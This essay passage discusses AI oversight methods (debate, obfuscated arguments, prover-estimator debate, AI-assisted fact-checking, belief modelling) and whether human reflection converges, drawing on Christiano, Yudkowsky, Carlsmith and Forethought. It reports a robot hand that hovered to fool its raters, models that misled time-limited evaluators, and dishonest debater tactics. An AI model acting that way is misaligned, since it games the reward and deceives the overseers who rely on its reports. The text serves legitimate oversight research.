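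Debate gives the job of finding objections to a second AI. Both AIs answer the question and take turns making short statements, and then a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In Irving, Christiano and Amodei's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one AI recommends Alaska while the other recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first AI points out that her passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. She can follow every step of this exchange even if she had never thought about her passport.

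The method depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical one, that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. They also prove a result about what debate could achieve with perfect players. Write J(q, x, y) = 1 if the judge accepts answer x to question q after hearing objection y. The answer survives a short debate if

there is an x such that, for every y, J(q, x, y) = 1.

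A reply to the objection adds another "there is", a reply to that adds another "for every", and so on. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer when both sides play perfectly. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. The proof is short because theorists already knew how to write every PSPACE problem as such an alternating formula.

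One of their examples, counting primes, shows how a debate can narrow to a single step. There are 18 primes from 1 to 64, but suppose Alice says there are 19. She has to divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. Since the total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks a half where it is. Alice then divides that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count, lower half | Alice's count, upper half | True counts |
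|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 11 | 8 | 11 and 7 |
| 33–64 | 4 | 4 | 4 and 3 |
| 49–64 | 2 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 49–56 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 49–52 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

After six rounds, Alice has committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge notices that 51 = 3 × 17, so Bob wins. The judge has checked only six additions and one number, without having to count the primes. A range up to 2^100, or about 10^30, would need only 100 rounds. If Alice had given the correct count of 18 at the start and divided her totals honestly, Bob would have had no false count to pick.

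The same approach seems ideal for the long-chain case. Alice states what she has established halfway through the ten million steps, and Bob chooses the half that contains the mistake. If they repeat this on each half he chooses, they reach a single step after 24 rounds, and the judge could then decide in an afternoon.

Halving works less well when the steps involve chance. If Alice is predicting the effects of a policy, she might choose an unusual but believable outcome at each step. A coin landing heads is unremarkable, so the judge would have no reason to reject any one step, but 100 heads in a row has a probability of about one in 10^30. Bob can sometimes point to a wildly improbable overall pattern, but Irving and colleagues don't think he will always have one. They leave finding a natural debate method for such predictions as an open problem.

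### What the judge has to be able to do

The judge in the theorem is an algorithm, so it applies its rule perfectly. A human judge has to accept that one line of argument can decide the question, which may feel unfair. If Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge should rule against Bob even though the judge still finds his other point moving.

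She also has to accept conclusions she dislikes. People tend to rate an argument as better when they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies, such as a majority vote of judges, training, or giving more weight to judges who do better on tests of reasoning. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier, because a judge who corrects her biases once someone points them out will do better with debaters than alone, but one who welcomes statements that flatter her biases may do worse. The paper suggests, only as an intuition, that debate may work above some threshold of ability and fail below it. The worry about the village fool is similar, though there the fool has to build a wiser successor rather than recognise a good argument.

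A judge can sometimes spot a contradiction without understanding the terms in it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof of several thousand pages, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. One of them denies that the free functor is unique. Someone who has never heard of a functor can still see that the denial conflicts with the other three statements. But unfamiliar words might make a trick harder to notice, and Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy.

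They admit that much human reasoning uses complex concepts that nobody can turn into mechanical rules like this. In the missing-concept case, two AIs could debate which society of artificial minds is better, and a human judge could follow much of it. She could check that the minds try to stay in the unfamiliar state, and that a conclusion follows from the premise that the state is a kind of joy. But debate narrows a question to a smaller one that the judge must still be able to answer. If the debaters disagreed about that premise, she would have to judge something for which she has no concept.

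Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that recognised a digit from six randomly chosen bright pixels 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two programs with access to the whole image took turns revealing six pixels in total. The first argued for the true digit and the second for a false one that it had to name at the start. The judge favoured the true digit 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. When the second program didn't have to commit to one false digit, the first won only 74.4% of debates with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

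The experiment shows that honesty can have an advantage when debaters know more than the judge. However, the debaters could not lie about the pixels, and the judge already knew what every digit looks like. The researchers also played an informal version in which people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and they found lying extremely difficult. They acknowledge that someone could accept this result and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions.

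### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob wins the debate about primes because he always knows which half contains the lie. Real debaters have limited computing power and may not know this. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates in which people argued about physics questions before human judges. They found several ways debaters could cheat and changed the rules to prevent them. For example, a dishonest debater could make a vague statement early on and later give it whichever meaning was convenient. The remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute.

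They couldn't find a remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. Suppose N is a number of several hundred digits, the product of two large primes. Alice argues that N has no factors other than 1 and itself:

1. N has no such factor below some number X.
2. N has no such factor above X.
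3. So N has no such factors.

Bob can run a quick test that shows N has factors without finding them. So he knows that at least one of Alice's first two claims is false, but not which. If he picks one, she divides that range again. To choose correctly every time, he would have to factor N, which nobody can do in a reasonable time. If he guesses, the chance that he is still disputing a false claim after twenty rounds is about one in a million. He could offer the judge a proof that his test is reliable, but Alice can reply that his proof also contains a mistake and that she doesn't know where.

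Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because Bob could explain that mistakes in his proof would be much easier to find than factors of N. They worry more about ordinary questions. A dishonest debater can support a false answer with a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and is about 50% likely to be true anyway. She supports that claim with another of the same sort, and continues until she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, debaters could do this for every physics question they studied.

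The honest arguments were not obviously different from the dishonest ones. In two examples, the honest debater had already made about thirty claims with less than half of the argument written out. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about individual claims for the honest side to win, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. An expert can be justifiably sure of an answer because of concepts and experience that a layperson lacks. A version of the argument that uses only the layperson's concepts may be so long that even the expert can't find a mistake in it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly points out that an AI's own calculation may be short even when the version a human could judge is too long for the AI to produce.

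This greatly weakens the 2018 result, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. If debaters have only polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano think a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. These are roughly the conclusions with a written proof that she could check herself, using some random numbers. If the debaters have time to write out such a proof in full, there is little need for a debate.

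Obfuscated arguments are a problem for real overseers, who hoped that AI helpers would show them where to look, but not for the definition of idealised deliberation. A person with unlimited time could try every possible factor of N, or check all ten million steps of an argument.

### Asking for probabilities instead of mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer form of debate in which Alice, rather than Bob, has to find the mistake. Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that smaller claim, and a human judges the last one. Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob's estimate is, but only if she gets the direction right.

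Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one, and it will usually be true, so Bob's estimate is only 0.1 too low. If she does the same in the next round, his error falls to about 0.01. Alice gains little from the false claim because she can't find it either. In the older form of debate, she could have won because Bob didn't know which claim was false.

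Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from gaining, on average, from false answers. Bob's strategy needs only moderately more computation than Alice's if each claim has few parts. The bound on its size includes the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in a round. This factor is 128 for two claims but over ten billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob's strategy using a procedure that nobody could run, because it requires the true answers. It shows that a good enough strategy exists, but developers would have to hope that training finds it.

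An honest Alice can win provided that she can answer every smaller question that comes up and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts never add up to a large doubt about the whole. More precisely, an argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

Their example is a claim that most studies support a drug. Suppose 40 out of 60 do. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 0.4, so the chance that ten or more are wrong is at most 0.4/10, or 4%. The argument therefore has ρ = 4. A proof in which all of 1,000 steps must be right has ρ = 1,000. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is always wrong, each step is 99.9% reliable but the proof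 always fails.

The protocol rejects true arguments that are unstable. That is the safer mistake, but it is a serious loss in the long-chain case. An argument divided into halves has ρ = 2 at each division, since both halves must be right, and ten million steps need 24 divisions. Training would then need roughly 2^24, or 17 million, debates before it gave Alice a useful signal, which is no better than checking steps at random. The reply therefore works best for conclusions that many separate pieces of evidence support, which were already easier to trust.

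The result also holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes that the human's final answers are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they have not solved the problem of systematic human error. They also report that an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and that three of them have since found and corrected the error. Experts missed it for a while, which is a small example of how hard it is to check a long argument.

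### Proofs that nobody has to follow

For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debaters might write proofs in Lean, so that a computer can check every step. AI systems have already proved some open Erdős conjectures this way. Once a computer has accepted such a proof, a person can know that the theorem is true even if nobody can understand the proof. The earlier AI proof of 1.2 million lines in Lean would take a person about ten years of full-time work to read at a minute a line.

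So a person can sometimes rely on a result that she could not have worked out and does not understand. She has to trust the program that checks the proof, but people can study that program once and use it for every proof afterwards. She also has to make sure that the formal statement means what she thinks it means, because the program can also certify a proof of the wrong statement.

Google DeepMind's definition requires more than this, because its overseer understands all of the AI's reasons. For a theorem, that seems more than anyone needs. If a mathematician only wants to use the result, a certificate is as good as an explanation. She would want the explanation if she hoped to learn something useful for the next problem, or to decide whether the theorem matters.

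This helps very little with the societies of artificial minds. Someone would first have to write "this society is better" as a formal statement, and people could reasonably disagree about every definition in it. Lean could then check whether the conclusion follows from those definitions, but not whether they capture what a fully informed person would care about, which was the original question.

### How people use an AI's help

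Whether real people become better judges with AI help depends partly on what the AI shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind using fact-checking, a task people already find difficult. People and an AI rated 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's AI model, and the researchers compared these ratings with labels from a separate group of high-quality human raters. The AI, which had a search engine, rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. The 475 people who rated them without AI help were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when the researchers took a majority vote on each sentence.

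The AI was less accurate than people on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

The researchers then tried ten forms of AI help, varying whether people saw search results, selected evidence, the AI's reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. People who saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence relied on the AI too much, including when it was wrong. Showing people only search results and quotations from the evidence improved their accuracy without this over-reliance. Combining the AI's confident ratings with those of people who had this help gave 91.3% accuracy, better than either the AI or people alone.

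This result is difficult for anyone who wants overseers to understand an AI's reasons, because the more of its reasoning people saw, the less they seemed to judge for themselves. A fully informed person would understand an argument rather than just read it and find it convincing, but real overseers may have trouble telling which of the two they are doing.

As people became better at the task with practice, even the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict made them worse. So developers can't test a method once and assume it will keep working. The study also used questions that people can answer, because it needed human labels for comparison. Jain and colleagues chose their raters for general competence, not for skill at checking facts, so it is hard to know how experts would have done.

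Earlier studies gave mixed results. Jain and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which an AI critic found problems better than individual people did, but a human working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. They summarise research from 2022 and 2023 as finding that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not. Most experiments since then have used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in these experiments, but the results are weaker evidence about whether humans can judge debates well.

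An AI that learns from human approval may learn to be convincing instead of right. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, and the people giving feedback, who were watching on video, rewarded it because it looked like a grasp. They also cite a 2024 study in which language models led people with limited time or skill to believe that the models' answers and programs were better than they were. This could happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the models were better at producing what people approve of than people were at checking it.

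Lang and Forré propose to correct for such mistakes by modelling what the person believes she has seen. If she gives the hovering hand 10 points because she thinks it has grasped the ball, developers can conclude that a real grasp is worth 10 points to her and hovering is not. Lang and Forré treat her score as a weighted sum: the value she places on each feature of the behaviour, such as a successful grasp, is multiplied by the extent to which she believes it is present, and the results are added up.

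Her scores may still fit more than one set of values. Suppose she cares about whether the hand grasps the ball and whether it leaves the ball undamaged, and she gives 10 points whenever she believes both. The two features could be worth 10 and 0 points, or 5 and 5. If she also gives 4 points when she believes the hand has grasped the ball but damaged it, they must be worth 4 and 6. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about what she sees vary enough to cover every combination of features that could really occur.

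This is a clever way to learn from a judge who gets facts wrong. It could help with the cancer treatment if she approved of it only because she wrongly believed it had no side effects. But the method estimates how much she values features she already has in mind. If the side effect is a state of mind she has no concept of, she may not have a value for it that the method could recover, however well developers understand her other beliefs.

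### Two copies who disagree

Krueger would trust a copy of himself without AI helpers over a copy with them if the two disagreed. That seems too hasty as a general rule, since the helpers might have told the copy with helpers something true and important. In the holiday debate, for example, the copy who hears about the passport will make the better choice.

It would help to know how the two copies do on questions with known answers. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the copy with helpers is right 90% of the time and the other 75%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the copy with helpers is

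(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 75%.

On this record, people should usually trust the copy with helpers. But the calculation assumes that the helpers behave the same way on the disputed question as they did on the test questions. They might be honest about arithmetic but misleading about how much power they should have. And as Krueger worried, good results on short questions can't show that the helpers are reliable on long ones.

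The kind of help also matters, since the fact-checking study suggests that a copy who saw only evidence deserves more trust than one who saw the AI's verdict. One could also give further copies different helpers, trained separately, and see whether they reach the same decision. If the decisions differ depending on the helpers, the helpers are probably partly determining them. If all the copies with helpers agree, and the unaided copy accepts the consideration that changed their minds as soon as she hears it, there is little reason to side with her earlier view.

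For questions of value, there may be no record to consult. The two copies might disagree about the societies of artificial minds because one has heard a comparison that the other has not, without either having made a mistake. Krueger would still prefer the unaided copy if what he wants is defined as what he would decide alone, but his reason would then be the definition, not that she is more likely to have noticed something.

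The commenter who answered Krueger doubted that helpers could always reproduce the unaided decision in the first place. Each time the person in his example runs the scrambling function F, it takes her hidden state S and the last output O, and produces new ones:

(S₁, O₁) = F(S₀, O₀), then (S₂, O₂) = F(S₁, O₁), and so on.

She can report the outputs but not the states. F is a cryptographic hash function, designed so that its outputs look random and a tiny change in the input changes the whole output. Two people with different hidden states could therefore report the same output today and completely different ones tomorrow. An AI that learns only from what they say could learn nothing.

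Debate can't get around this, although it is good at checking long calculations. Alice could claim to know S and O after half of the steps, Bob could dispute one half, and they could keep halving the disputed part until they disagreed about a single use of F. The judge couldn't check that step, because she has never seen F or S. A sufficiently detailed brain scan would contain both, so the argument doesn't apply to Christiano's 2012 definition, which starts from a model of the person's brain. Somebody would still have to run F once for every step, since a hash function has no known shortcut.

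Human thought is probably not as chaotic as a hash function, since people often predict what their friends will come to think about a new question. But moods and half-forgotten memories do affect what people think of next, and no AI can learn all of them from conversation. If these influences changed a person's final verdict, that verdict would depend on accidents that she herself would regard as irrelevant, and it would be hard to see why an AI should try to reproduce it. If they changed only how she reached the verdict, an AI could predict it without imitating the thoughts that led her there.

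## Whether human reflection settles on one answer, and on the right one

Even if a deliberator can understand the options, her verdict must also stop changing, be the same from any reasonable starting point, and be right. A verdict can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others, as a simple game with coloured balls illustrates.

Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If she repeats this forever, the share of red balls will, with probability 1, settle at some value between 0% and 100%, with every value equally likely. Two people who start with identical urns have an even chance of ending with majorities of different colours. The early draws matter most. After a hundred draws, the final share of red is rarely more than ten percentage points from its value at that point. Reflection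 would resemble this process if accepting one argument made a person more likely to accept others of the same kind.

Now suppose she always adds a ball of the other colour. The share of red then settles at one half, whatever mixture she starts with. Everyone who plays reaches the same answer, but that doesn't make it the right answer to any particular question. If they used the game to estimate what share of patients a drug cures, they would all agree and nearly always be wrong. And someone who always sides with the last argument she heard may never settle on anything.

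### Acting only where people would agree

The best-known proposal for using the convergence of human reflection is coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky would have an AI apply the same reasoning to humanity's future by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together instead of reflecting in isolation.

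Three terms describe how the extrapolation can run into trouble:

- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can calculate.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone might not want a banana if he got one, but complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now. Fred would agree about box B at once, but he might find the wishes of a much-changed future self incomprehensible.

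Spread among the answers is a sign that the deliberation depends on the path it takes or hasn't settled. A great distance between the person and their idealised self is a sign that only an altered version of the person could grasp the options.

The AI acts on coherence, Yudkowsky's term for strong agreement between the extrapolated wishes of many people, with little muddle or spread and no strong opposition. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no one alive can follow. Yudkowsky thinks the AI probably shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. By the same reasoning,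 a forecast that future people would treasure the quality with no name is a reason not to rule out a society of artificial minds that has it, but not yet a reason to build one.

So the proposal allows that people might still disagree about some things. Where the future depends on decisions humanity has not yet made, the AI leaves the options open. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, it calls a programmer or shuts down. That seems much better than assuming disagreement will disappear, but it depends on the AI measuring the disagreement correctly. If its models of different people all shared a mistake, it might find agreement where there was none, and it would then have no reason to shut down.

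The programmers supply only a first procedure, which works out what procedure people would prefer instead. Yudkowsky allowed that different reasonable first procedures might all lead to the same final one, or that each might lead to a different one that endorses itself. He thought it quite unlikely that there was a single grand theory of morality for everyone to find. Two days after drafting the rules about how much agreement the AI needs, he concluded that they might not belong in the first procedure, because if a system starts by requiring compromise, that requirement may be almost impossible to remove.

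Christiano's 2012 definition relies more directly on reflection settling. In a later discussion he said he would let reflection continue long enough "that we expect it to have converged adequately". A critic hoped that an AI could skip this by inferring people's goals from their behaviour. Christiano asked what it would infer from a committee that had not yet reached a good compromise. The committee's past decisions don't contain that compromise, so the AI would have to predict how the members would work it out. He saw it as an advantage that the AI needs only to predict people and doesn't need a theory of rational minds. But we could know that deliberation will settle without knowing where, just as anyone can predict at the start of the first urn game that the share of red will settle but not what the share will be.

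### Whether present agreement would last

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that humanity is not most of the way to a shared answer, even though people already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many societies have come to reject slavery and accept democracy. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. A surprising number of people who read their drafts expected even a global dictator to have a good chance of reaching that point.

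Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that health and wealth help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters wants people to be healthy, and so does someone who thinks what matters is getting what you want. They will disagree when technology can do much more than keep people healthy. The first may aim for undifferentiated bliss in which nobody has many meaningful preferences left, and the second may see little value in that.

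People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If groups no longer needed each other's approval or trade, their moral views might not stay so similar.

People have done little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now may end up far apart. Forethought treats moral reflection as at least partly like a random walk. Two people who start from the same place and walk 10 metres in any direction are still near each other, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. This comparison doesn't settle whether something in reflection steers people towards the same answer, as a slope may lead walkers into the same valley.

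Past moral progress isn't clear evidence that human reflection settles on the right answer. People judge history by modern values, so a trend towards those values is bound to look like progress to them. The trend might have been different if Germany had won the Second World War, or it might be due to an industrial economy that will not last. Some past improvements also happened because mistreated groups protested. Chickens can't protest, and people could design digital minds that never would.

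Forethought's main reason for doubting that reflection would lead people to the same view is that ethics has many "free parameters", details that general principles don't fix. Suppose two people reflect and both become classical utilitarians. They could still disagree about what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including experiences no human has ever had. If there is no objective fact about these things, it's hard to see why they would give exactly the same answers. Even if they had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of twenty independent details, they would agree on all twenty only about 12% of the time.

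How much it matters if people still disagree after reflection depends on how much value a small mistake would lose. Moorhouse and MacAskill argued in an earlier essay that only a narrow range of futures achieve most of the possible value, so one mistaken detail could lose most of it. But if a future that gets nineteen details out of twenty right is nearly as good as the best one, the disagreement would lose little value even if their argument against convergence is correct.

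Better advice from AI would remove many factual and logical mistakes. Each person might be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. But people may not want to act on the results. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that endless reflection would leave them unable to justify favouring their partner over strangers, and still buy the present. It is also unclear whether wealth makes people more altruistic. The world's billionaires hold $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

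Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade between people who still disagree. A group that values only bliss and a group that values mainly wisdom might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise, which would give each group most of what it wanted. Trade works badly when two groups want to use the same resources in incompatible ways, and a group could also use threats to extort the others. Still, the possibility of trade means that a good outcome might not require everyone to reach the same answer on reflection.

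Some people think there is a single answer and that AI systems have already begun to find it. In the 2026 exchange *Dialogue*, the AI safety researcher known as Davidad says leading language models now grasp a "natural abstraction" of what it means to be good. He doesn't claim that they always act on it, and compares them to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in exams. The other speaker replies that nobody has found such a concept, and that models give contradictory answers depending on how people ask. Davidad says talking to the models restored his confidence in the idea, and that existing benchmarks don't capture it well. His conversations seem to be weak evidence for convergence, since the models learned from much the same human writing and also adapt to the person they are talking to.

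### Choosing how to idealise someone

Finding out what an idealised person would conclude requires deciding how to idealise her, and Joe Carlsmith has argued that nothing clearly determines the right way to do this. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. This "galaxy Joe" can explain what is good about the patterns only by saying that it is a bit like happiness, or abstract jazz. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather have a field of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe calls a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or made a serious error.

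The same doubt arises in more ordinary cases. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who reads it will think it improved her understanding, but if she hears about its effects beforehand, she may consider it brainwashing. Whether her idealised self is an altruist may therefore depend on whether that self has read the novel.

Carlsmith considers three ways to settle such questions. The first is to find a procedure that is best for everyone, and the obvious candidate is to give people all the facts. That helps a man who takes his puppy to the park without knowing that it is an unconscious robot. But suppose someone believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ in any way that matters. He has to give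 up one of these beliefs, and more facts may not help him decide which.

Another way to choose the procedure is to use whichever one the person favours. But she may be torn between several, or favour a different one depending on what she has recently read. She may even prefer a procedure that ends inquiry early and leaves her permanently deceived, and if her present preference decides which procedure is right, she can't be mistaken in preferring it.

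The remaining way to choose a procedure for idealising a person is to use the one she would favour if she were idealised, which is circular unless someone has already said how to idealise her. Requiring that she approve of the procedure after going through it doesn't help much, because a procedure that turned her into someone who cares only about paperclips could easily leave her approving of it.

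Adding more checks doesn't end the regress either. Carlsmith imagines defining what is valuable for him as whatever ten copies of himself would conclude after a thousand years, with another ten copies spending a thousand years on each step. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

Carlsmith also thinks this picture makes people too passive. Suppose a fully informed woman wonders whether pleasure is good, and believes that it is good if she would think so when fully informed. She already has all the information, so she can only ask herself again what she thinks. At some point she has to make up her mind without an external standard. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be like the villain Voldemort. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, because he isn't obliged to accept the values of someone he would become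 under certain conditions.

This is a strong argument against saying that an idealised verdict makes something valuable, but a weaker one against relying on such a verdict for advice. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his plausible idealised selves would want to fill the universe with helium or spend their lives eating bricks, so he can learn from what most of them would reject. Christiano largely accepts the argument, and thinks the idealised verdict is a useful guide to what is good but doesn't really work as a definition. He would idealise in small steps, with people at each step approving the next. He expects this to help most at the beginning, when people are fending off catastrophes or fighting each other. After that, they would face hard questions about which kind of idealisation is best.

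Someone might still bet on convergence. If all reasonable ways of reflecting lead to the same answer, a person who sticks to her present convictions may miss it. If they lead to different answers, no outcome is better than another, and she loses nothing by reflecting. One of Carlsmith's readers objected that this works only for people whose values are still vague. Someone who is already sure that she wants to reduce suffering could lose something she cares about by deferring to a procedure that leads her to a different conclusion. That seems right. She would need some reason to think the procedure will correct her mistakes and not merely change her mind.

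### How a very long deliberation could go wrong

An early objection to Christiano's 2012 definition was that thinking for so long might damage the person doing it. One reader imagined kidnapping Christiano, putting him in a box, and telling him he would spend the rest of his life answering an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure a man of cancer. After ten years he might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Giving him entertainment might distract him from the question or change his values. If the simulation ended when he answered, he would have a reason not to answer.

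Christiano replied that the simulated person would be much better off, since she could start by creating pleasant surroundings and colleagues. The reader thought this might make things worse. She might create an attractive companion, then other comforts, and put off the problem indefinitely. She loses nothing by waiting inside the simulation, so another million years of comfort may always seem harmless. Her first decisions about her surroundings would also influence her later ones, as the early draws do in the first urn game. Another critic thought keeping a whole society productive, while preventing its values and her own from drifting, was far too hard for one person.

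She may also work out that she is hypothetical and, as Christiano conceded, change some of her moral views as a result. That is a problem even if she stays sane and works hard, because her verdict would partly reflect her own situation, which the people relying on it don't share.

A sheltered deliberator might also miss something that only experience could teach her. The journalist Christopher Hitchens defended waterboarding as an acceptable method of interrogation until he underwent it, then quickly changed his mind. Christiano's answer is that idealised people can choose any experience they expect to improve their views, and can wait until they are ready for it. This is better than having events force experiences on them, but they still have to guess correctly which ones would help. They might pass over one they need because they think they already know enough, as Hitchens presumably did.

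Christiano's later picture of good deliberation is much less strange. He imagines a community of recognisable humans who talk, raise new generations, and carefully change the things they dislike about themselves one at a time. Meanwhile, AI systems would earn money for them and protect them, so that competition with others didn't decide what they came to believe. He has guessed that each year of delay before settling space loses about a billionth of the value at stake, so a million years of thought would lose only about 0.1%. But he was not sure that people would pause for long enough. He had imagined ten years or perhaps a generation, and granted that even this might not be realistic.

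The computer scientist Wei Dai doubts that people know how to think well without competition. In his view, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies that adopted them conquered others or grew richer. He suggests that people hold beliefs partly to signal something about themselves, as they do with clothes, so standards of reasoning may drift the way fashions do. Competition has so far weeded out some of the worst results, but a community protected from competition might have no such check.

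Christiano agrees that competition is a useful check and finds removing it scary. Careful people could imitate it by looking for choices that would make them lose in open competition and asking whether they still endorse those choices. But he sees little evidence that societies get permanently stuck with bad standards, and he thinks failures to protect people from violence and theft explain many past declines. Wei Dai replies that direct evidence of permanent decline would be hard to find because nobody can observe the far future. He offers recent examples of decline from both sides of American politics, but these show only that standards can fall over a few years.

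Wei Dai asked Christiano how much of the future's potential value people would lose by deliberating badly, and himself guessed over 50%. Christiano guessed 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from "hard" ones. He thought competition might halve the easy failures but would do little about the hard ones. Much of the first 10% came from the risk that people would use AI to lock in a poor view before they had finished thinking, so he was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment.

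According to Forethought, MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after coming across some of the arguments about convergence and trade, and later settled on 5% to 10%, which implies an expected loss of at least 90%. His estimate isn't directly comparable with the other guesses because it covers every reason a surviving humanity might fall short. None of these figures comes from data. The gap between Christiano's 20% and Wei Dai's figure of over 50% probably reflects different views about whether people eventually notice their mistakes.

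### What happens when people do reflect

Experiments with philosophers suggest that irrelevant details affect moral judgements even among people whose job involves careful reflection. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman published a study of more than 300 professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Participants judged pairs of moral cases, including two in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case someone can save them by diverting the trolley towards one person, and in the other by pushing a person into its path. Philosophers who saw the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two cases alike. The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgements about as much as those of the other participants, and it also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

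In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. This didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues involved, or said they already had a stable opinion, were no less susceptible to it.

A career of reflection doesn't seem to produce agreement either. David Bourget and David Chalmers polled nearly 1,800 philosophers for the 2020 PhilPapers survey. About 32% accepted or leaned towards ethical theories based on duties, 31% towards those based on consequences, and 37% towards those based on virtues, with some choosing more than one. They agreed more on individual cases. In the trolley problem, for example, 63% would divert the trolley and 13% would not.

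Organised discussion can bring people's views closer together or push them further apart. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters for a long weekend, with briefing materials and moderators, to discuss five national issues. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, and came to dislike each other less. In an earlier experiment, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had 63 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, with each city's residents in separate groups. Each group became more uniform and more extreme in its views, and the two cities ended up further apart.

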